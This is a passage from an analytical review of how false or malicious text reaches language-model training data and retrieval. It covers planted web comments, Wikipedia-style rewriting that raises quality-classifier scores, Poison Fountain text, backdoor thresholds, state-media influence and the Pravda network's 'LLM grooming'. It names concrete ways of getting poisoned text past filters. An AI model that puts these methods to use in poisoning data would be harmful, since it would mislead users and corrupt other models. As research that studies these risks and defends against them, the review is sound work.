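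The paper's figures aren't fully consistent. Its introduction gives an inclusion rate of 0.15% instead of 0.13%, which would lower the number of attempts to about 167,000. The main text describes a sample of 181,857 pages from 200 crawl files, while the appendix counts more than twice that many pages with comments in only 100 files. The 23% must therefore come from a different sample and is best read as a rough figure, though none of these discrepancies changes the order of magnitude.

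The estimate also leaves out the moderators and spam filters that many live sites have, which a stored copy of a page doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. Common Crawl takes a new sample each month, so it may not revisit a page after the comment appears. The figures also apply to one pipeline, and a developer who strips out comments before filtering would block this route almost entirely.

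Planted comments are also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiments. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680. To get the same amount of malicious text into the corpus, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than 200,000 successful posts. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so it is unclear whether 250 short comments would be enough.

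Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 and conclude that attackers could plant more text through comments. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of a finished corpus, so they aren't directly comparable. An attacker would also have to comment on every crawled page with a comment section to reach 0.13%. The comparison does show that guarding Wikipedia alone would leave most of a corpus unprotected.

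### Better wording did not help

Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get more planted comments past quality filters by revising them. GPT-4.1 wrote comments that made false claims, defamed public figures or misstated which company had made a model. After each round, it received feedback on which comments had survived and revised them. Survival did not rise significantly over the rounds, which suggests that the filters were not responding to the planted text itself.

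The likely reason is that the classifier scores the whole page, and a few dozen words make little difference to a long article's score. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less often than pages with their original comments (7.2%). Whether an attacker's comment is polished or absurd therefore makes little difference to its chances. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter on a page that scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic. An attacker who writes the whole page has much more influence over the score.

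### Preferences that mostly faded

To test how planted comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 questions for each of three pairs of companies, with answers that always favoured the first company: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed 40 questions and answers from each set into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and kept the other 20 for testing. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the first company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

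Without planted text, the largest model favoured the first company 52.5% of the time. The table shows how much planted text changed that figure before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Planted share of training tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
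| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, although none of the tuning data was about the planted rivalry or tried to correct it. More of the effect remained in the smallest model, where the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs, so the shifts of two or three points in the last column are hard to distinguish from noise.

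The planted text in these tests had labels marking a user's question and an assistant's answer. A filter could easily spot these labels, and few real comments would contain them. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the shift in the largest model was just as strong before instruction tuning (18.2 points) but was gone afterwards (−0.3 points).

Zhang and colleagues had found that planted beliefs did persist through post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues' larger models were trained on less text for their size. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither team tested this. Models in current use are far larger and get much more post-training, so the decline with size in Graf and colleagues' models may or may not continue in them.

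The largest model was also trained on far more comments than the 250 documents in the inclusion estimate. Its training data came to about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest rate, 0.001%, corresponds to some 10,000 comments and the highest to about a million. Graf and colleagues showed that comments can reach a corpus and that large numbers of them can shift a model's preferences before instruction tuning, but not that a few hundred would change what a chatbot tells its users.

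### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work for planting text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to put one on a respectable site without the publisher's approval. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, the stored page held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a reader opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens.

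They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that did run the advertisements. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% displayed their content in a separate frame that text extraction does not reach. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but all of it was suggestions generated by Google or stray code rather than advertisers' writing. The finding covers advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers put on their own pages as ordinary text.

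Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted text. They put several kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Only 1.2% of the gibberish attacks and 1.0% of the attacks that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived. For the attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of pages, but the harmful content survived in 70%.

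Claims that one company was better than another survived paraphrasing in 65.3% of pages. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it discards strange strings and keeps fluent assertions, including false ones. Paraphrasing would therefore disrupt the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, but would protect much less against ordinary lies.

### A fake disease on a preprint server

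The experiments described so far used private copies of data. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar in public. They invented a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes, and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. The server has since removed them, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

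ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* says users with sore, itchy eyes might have received the diagnosis. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* says it was painfully obvious that the information in the fakes was wrong.

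Filters favour preprint servers, and Dolma 3's developers gave arXiv extra weight. A server usually checks submissions only lightly, so a fake paper can appear under the same domain as thousands of honest ones. There were also no accurate pages about bixonimania to compete with the fake ones.

However, the case does not show that anyone poisoned a model's training data. These chatbots can search the web, so they may have fetched the fake studies, or pages that mentioned them, while answering. A model trained after the studies appeared could also have learned the name in pretraining. Asking the same model the question with web search off, or comparing models trained before and after the studies went online, would help separate the two explanations.

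Retrieval is much easier to exploit than training data. A single page can be enough if a search engine ranks it highly for an unusual query, and the page doesn't have to survive deduplication, a quality classifier or post-training. The damage is also easier to undo, since a chatbot can't fetch a page that its host has deleted, although copies elsewhere may remain. Besides making false claims, a fetched page can contain hidden instructions that change how the model behaves. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that fetch documents or act on a user's behalf, such instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

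Reddit and public code repositories have the same weakness, because strangers publish there under a well-known domain, but none of the experiments above measured them separately. A planted Reddit answer with enough votes could also become one of the DCLM classifier's examples of good writing, because DCLM's reference set includes highly voted Reddit answers. However, a single example among hundreds of thousands would hardly change the classifier's scores.

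## Writing text to look like a good source

Quality classifiers respond strongly to style, so someone who writes a whole page can influence its score far more than a commenter, who has little influence. Whoever writes a dubious page can therefore make it read like an encyclopedia on any site, without needing a lapsed domain or a poorly monitored Wikipedia article.

### Ordinary pages rewritten like Wikipedia

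*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, which Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz released in May 2026, measures how much a document's style affects its classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were from Nemotron-CC and imitate the ratings of the language models Mixtral and Nemotron.

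The last column gives the share of restyled pages that reached the usual cutoff of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or lower.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These percentages come from the body of the paper. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the ACL conference version of July 2026 still contains both figures. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

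A shift of 6% is large compared with what the filter normally admits. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's text, so admitting another 6% of FineWeb's pages would enlarge FineWeb-Edu by roughly two thirds, if those pages were of typical length and few of the pages already admitted dropped out.

One of the restyled pages was an enthusiastic review of a tea with chocolate chips. The rewritten version has a heading and reports that "a user" found the tea comforting. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the cutoff. A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A worksheet on binary code that already scored 4.17 barely changed, ending at 4.15.

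Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. The restyled versions scored higher on average in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the restyled pages scored above the median original page. Subject also affected scores, with science pages among the highest.

These classifiers learn from a language model's ratings, so the bias could come from those ratings. To check, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to Llama 3. Three students rated each page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a later Llama model. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the language model's ratings.

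The human check is weaker evidence than the main experiment. The researchers chose the 100 pages from those whose scores changed most after restyling, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A rater could also score every page 0.77 points too high without favouring any style. The paper does not compare the students' ratings of the original and restyled versions, which would show whether Wikipedia's style impressed them less.

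### Style, tidiness or real improvement

Some restyled pages may deserve their higher scores by FineWeb-Edu's standard, because the instructions behind it award points for coherent organisation and clear writing. The experiment also did not compare the Wikipedia style with any other. A language model wrote every restyled page, so its usual polish might have raised the scores even if the pages had not resembled Wikipedia.

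*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) tested ways of rewriting web pages to get more usable training data, and scored the results with DCLM's classifier. Part of each method's top-scoring tenth came from pages that had originally scored too low to keep. That share was 42.5% for Wikipedia-style rewriting, 39.0% for small edits such as deleting clutter, and 31.0% for a plain request to rephrase. Cleaning up a rejected page can therefore be enough to give it a high score, even without Wikipedia's style. The methods used different language models, so the gaps between them may have little to do with style.

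Training a model specifically to rewrite pages had a much larger effect. Yu and Xiong rewarded a small model for raising a page's rating from another quality model while preserving its meaning, structure and length. This time 63.5% of the top tenth came from low-scoring originals. The DCLM score needed to reach the top tenth rose from 0.018 for the original pages to more than 0.2. The rewriter had never trained on DCLM's scores, so learning to raise one model's ratings also helped it raise another's. About 95% of the originals' key points survived, according to an automatic check.

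Rewritten text can also be better training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models and averaged their results on 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with high educational scores | 11.82 |
| Half those pages, half Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages | 13.14 |
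| Half those pages, half low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |
| DCLM's filtered web text | 13.77 |
| Half high-scoring pages, half rewrites of such pages as maths problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style improved on the originals but did not beat DCLM's text, and turning pages into maths problems worked much better. The third row matters most for source credibility because it shows that pages the educational filter had scored 0 or 1 became useful once a language model had rewritten them.

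Developers who want better benchmark results have good reason to restyle pages themselves. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nemotron-CC's developers rephrased two trillion tokens. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), 81.7% of the added rewritten documents came from pages a filter would normally have excluded. A faithful rewrite keeps a page's errors along with its facts, so a badly written false page that would have failed the filter can enter the training data as a well-written one, even if its author never tried to deceive the filter.

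### Fluent text with deliberate errors

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment shows that presentation can reverse a filter's decision. They did not select false pages or train a model on the restyled ones, so the experiment does not show how well a filter handles text known to be wrong or whether a model would learn anything false from it.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on false text already in circulation. Some website owners who object to AI crawlers redirect them to a service called Poison Fountain, which returns fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors. The team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and examined 158 of them by hand. Of those 158, 69.6% contained at least one error of fact, logic or software use, and 41.8% contained a fabricated fact.

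FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for documents from FineWeb. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of English pages from a raw crawl. Format is probably part of the reason, because most of the text resembles technical documentation, which explains things much as teaching material does.

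Complete pipelines apply other rules as well, and the results varied widely. The table shows the share of documents that survived each one.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The last row understates how often ordinary English pages survive filtering, because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. Counting only English pages, about 31% survived FineWeb's rules and about 54% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text therefore did worse than ordinary English pages under FineWeb's rules and about as well under C4's.

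Most of the rejections came from one rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Documentation full of symbols and numbers often fails it, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often than false documentation. False articles in ordinary prose would easily pass.

Code filters did no better at finding errors. A public pipeline for selecting code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples had defects, both before and after filtering. This test assumes that somebody uploads the code to public repositories, where such pipelines get their data.

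Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output. The study of medical misinformation in The Pile trained models on fluent false articles, but the researchers put those articles into an existing corpus. None of these experiments tested both whether a false page passes a quality classifier and whether training on that page affects a model's answers.

### Why filters catch gibberish

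Quality filters do stop some attacks. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) designed texts that let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it. An optimisation procedure chooses the words so that the model learns a secret response to a secret prompt, even though that exchange never appears in the data. The method worked when these texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

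However, the texts are strings of unrelated words and fragments, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA marked them all as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise them. They do not report how many ordinary pages the classifier would also have rejected, so it is unclear how much useful text this defence would remove.

Gibberish is easy to detect because its words rarely occur together in normal writing. The web text most like it is probably keyword spam, which classifiers see often among their examples of ordinary web text. A false sentence about a town's lead readings is harder to detect because it may differ from a true one by a single word. This fits what Nait Saada and colleagues concluded, that classifiers are better at removing bad text than at finding the best.

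Filters that keep text with low perplexity have the same weakness. They may even favour false text from a language model, since such text tends to be predictable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb's.

The chance of detection therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal. Planting a backdoor, or secret response, may require strange text, while spreading a false claim requires only sentences that state it. Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when they paraphrased planted text, which removed most of the gibberish but left most of the claims. However, a backdoor in otherwise normal writing can also be hard to spot. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran text from three published poisoning attacks through the pipelines, its survival rate differed from that of clean versions by at most 6.4 percentage points.

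They also tested text that makes sense for only a few words at a time. Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, chooses each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones. Between 2.0% and 6.7% of its pages passed the three text pipelines. In the DCLM pipeline, the learned classifier removed Nepenthes pages, so classifiers offer some protection against incoherent text.

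Rules offer less protection, because they depend heavily on layout. The team built its own version of another crawler trap and varied the page format. Depending on the format, between zero and 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's rules, while at most 4.4% passed DCLM's pipeline.

The team searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public corpus, and found one page from Nepenthes. One sentence on the page runs together the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas.

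### Machine-written pages in general

Quality classifiers may favour text written by language models even when nobody is trying to game the filter. DCLM's classifier and one of the classifiers used for *GneissWeb* were trained partly on synthetic examples of good text. Poison Fountain's high scores fit this pattern, but its text resembles documentation, so it is a poor guide to how ordinary machine-written pages would score.

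In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) surveyed whole sites and found that 20.9% of those Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose. They call this a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models. They examined only pages that pass Dolma's rule-based quality filter, so rules of that kind would not keep this text out of a corpus.

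Neither survey ran a quality classifier on the pages, so it is unknown how much, if at all, such classifiers favor machine-written text. If machine-written pages passed a filter at twice the rate of other pages, their share would rise from 24% before filtering to 39% afterwards. Many of those pages may be accurate, since the 24% includes pages that people wrote and then had a language model edit.

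Machine-written text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the most central domains and 27.5% of pages from the least central. Common Crawl's preference for well-linked domains therefore already reduces the share of machine-written text in its crawl.

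## State media and influence campaigns in training corpora

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. The term covers both the BBC, which makes its own editorial decisions, and Russia's RT, which does not. Journalists at these outlets produce large amounts of fluent, well-organised prose, and anyone can usually read it for free. Filters designed to remove spam let such pages through, as their developers intend, so a government that runs newspapers doesn't need to buy a lapsed domain or disguise its claims as an encyclopedia article to get them into training data.

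### Government scripts in a Chinese corpus

The most detailed evidence is about China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, which start with the contents of an open corpus and end with the answers of commercial chatbots.

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers had published from scripts written by the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made by cleaning and deduplicating older versions of Common Crawl.

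To compare two documents, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each one and calculated the cosine similarity:

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times run i appears in the first and second documents. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no run in common score 0. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents that each contain 500 runs, none repeated, would match if they shared 100. The cutoff is low because a crawled page also contains advertisements and other clutter, but people who read the matched pairs generally suspected copying.

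About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of official outlets would miss the other 88%. However, a page can match even if its author disagrees with the text, as when a blogger quotes an official speech at length to mock it.

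Waight and colleagues also found that the corpus contained 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That ratio overstates the difference, because it includes copies of state text from any site but Wikipedia text only from its own. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

In Russia, text from state media also spreads to other news outlets. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* examined how often Russian outlets used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet had used it. It estimates that the state outlet's use led the other outlet to use the quotation in 24.2% of cases on average, and in 24.7% for the radio station Echo of Moscow, which it cites as an independent outlet that shares sources with state media.

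### From the corpus to the model

Outsiders cannot search the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised state text. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

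The wording of the state phrases was probably in the models' training data, though perhaps from a site that had copied it. Predictable endings are a less likely explanation for the completions, because the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the comparison phrases. The test does not show that the text affected the models' output about politics.

The third study does test an effect of training. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions, which differed in the documents they used:

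- news articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated ones left out

All versions then got the same instruction tuning in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 political questions with those of a Llama 2 model given only the instruction tuning, and judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, each version's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time.

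After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents moved the answers in the same direction, so part of the shift comes from training on any Chinese text. But the scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar subjects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary pages answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

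The shift also appeared in other languages. It was largest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean.

The result is causal because the researchers changed only the training text. But it probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. State-scripted news made up nearly all of this model's Chinese training text, while less than 2% of the Chinese text in CulturaX matches such news. The model was also trained on it last, and models tend to retain recent training text better. The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but acknowledge not knowing how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

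### Answers in Chinese and in other languages

If state media affects commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

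When language models judged the answers, the gap was wider in larger models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

The pattern also held for real users' questions, including 822 requests to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. In a sample of political requests in Chinese, half were for help writing essays or documents for work, and 30% were for information or opinions. Some of those users may well have wanted the official line, but many were asking an open question.

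These experiments show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, since Chinese and English texts about China differ in many other ways. For example, Chinese people may write more favourably about their own country, as people in many countries do.

The sixth study therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that the country's own media should supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, according to an index from Reporters Without Borders, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two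 languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language.

This is a correlation between countries. The models did not show the same pattern when asked about the United States or China in these languages, which is evidence against the idea that some languages produce politer answers. But people who fear punishment may also avoid criticising their government in blogs and forums. Training on that text would bias a model in the same direction even if the developer removed every page of state media. Waight and colleagues concede that each of the six studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together.

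An article on the politics site Good Authority reports that a repeat of the audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries again found that answers favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

Training text from one side of a conflict does not always make a model take that side. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked four models about ten Russian wartime narratives, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. All four came from the same Google model, which other developers had adapted for different groups of speakers. The model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. The study shows that a model's intended audience is a poor guide to how it will answer, but it compares finished models and does not isolate which part of their training was responsible.

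### State media from 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They matched its outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every page at those addresses. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without repeats from different crawls.

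Li and colleagues reduced State Media Monitor's seven grades to two, "controlled" and "independent". The labels describe who makes editorial decisions, and the researchers say they do not judge whether an outlet's reporting is true. Qatar's Al Jazeera and China's Xinhua are both in the controlled group.

The share of English state media pages from outlets labelled as controlled rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year, and unlike earlier labels, those count US government broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on that change.

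Over the same period, state media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19%, after peaking at 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of the whole corpus.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |

Controlled outlets therefore supply only slightly more of the corpus than they did in 2013, while independent outlets have almost disappeared from it.

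Most of the change happened in two steps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. From late 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking crawlers.

These pages had all passed FineWeb's rule-based filters. Li and colleagues did not count state media in the raw crawl, so their figures do not show whether the rules favour it. FineWeb does not use a quality classifier. A classifier that scores news writing low might remove much of what both groups publish.

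Sources that make up a small percentage of a corpus can still supply a large share of its text on one subject. Li and colleagues found 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. This difference gives a quality classifier no basis for scoring either version higher. Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the extracted statements on most topics related to Crimea, though the study leaves out private media, which have also written a great deal about it.

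Li and colleagues' method also misses copies of state text on other sites. They put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but we would also expect some gap if most state text reaches a corpus through other sites.

### Which news sites refuse crawlers

A separate study of news sites supports Li and colleagues' explanation for the recent fall. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used archived robots.txt files to trace how many sites had asked Common Crawl not to crawl them.

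| Date | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 43.0% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.2% | 3.1% |

The dates fit only loosely, because most of these refusals came before independent state media dropped out of FineWeb in late 2024. This may be because a few large broadcasters in countries such as Australia, Britain and Canada supply much of the independent total, so a late decision by one or two of them could have a big effect. Li and colleagues do not break the fall down by outlet.

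Robots.txt files also make misinformation sites look more open than they are, because a site can refuse a crawler's requests without using robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block them. For another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers did not test Common Crawl's crawler this way or examine any training data.

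Publishers have good reasons to refuse. Many depend on subscriptions or advertising and may lose readers to a chatbot that repeats their reporting. A state outlet whose purpose is to spread a government's views, however, benefits from being copied. Waight and colleagues add that state-owned outlets have avoided many of the financial pressures on private news, which may be why they often have no paywall.

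### Languages with little other text

State media makes up a much larger share of the corpus in some smaller languages. The table shows eight of the 14 languages with the highest shares in FineWeb-2.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
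| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The figure is only 1.0% for Russian, even though Russia has more state media pages in FineWeb-2 than any other country, because there is so much other Russian text.

The last column does not show which government controls the outlets, and a language may have state outlets from more than one country. The table also shows why a developer might not want to discard state media altogether. In Māori or Scottish Gaelic, public broadcasters supply much of the available professional writing, and State Media Monitor classifies them all as independent.

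Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Governments that control the media in small languages often meet all these conditions. So do health ministries, and a smaller study of official vaccination schedules suggested that they influence models in a similar way. An institution can have this influence without intending to deceive anyone or even knowing that language models exist.

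### The Pravda network

Other publishers do seem to have language models in mind. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, about 40 of them in Russian with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites look independent of one another, but they only republish material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). That model's developers removed the network's sites from their training data.

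The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argued in February 2025 that so many articles with so few apparent readers must be meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". The following month, the rating company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots with false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

Wikipedia also contains links to the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them in many language editions, including 28 links in the Bashkir edition and 25 in the Tatar, both minority languages of Russia. Most pointed to the network's first site, which is about Crimea. Such links could raise the network's sites in Common Crawl's ranking and put their pages into reference sets built from pages Wikipedia cites.

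The number of articles is probably less alarming than it sounds. If all 3.6 million had reached the 9.7 billion deduplicated pages behind Dolma 3, they would have made up 0.04% of the pages. Deduplication would probably have removed many of them, since they repeat text from elsewhere. The 3.6 million articles still far outnumber the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, but false claims about the war in Ukraine, unlike a backdoor, compete with a great deal of other text.

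### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute NewsGuard's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

Their alternative explanation is the data void, a topic that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only a Pravda page.

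In April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Of those 34, only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned readers about the site, though about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

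The questions that led to Pravda sites fit the data-void explanation. Three of the study's 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and the other ten concerned narrow claims. If every question had been equally likely to produce a Pravda reference, about eight of the 34 references would have come from the three questions about well-known claims, but none did. However, the researchers wrote five of the narrow questions to match particular Pravda stories, so it is unsurprising that a search found those stories.

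The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned a newer test deliberately limited to questions about data voids. GDI published the results in October 2026 as *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, which covers 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims.

| Test | Questions | Result |
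|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
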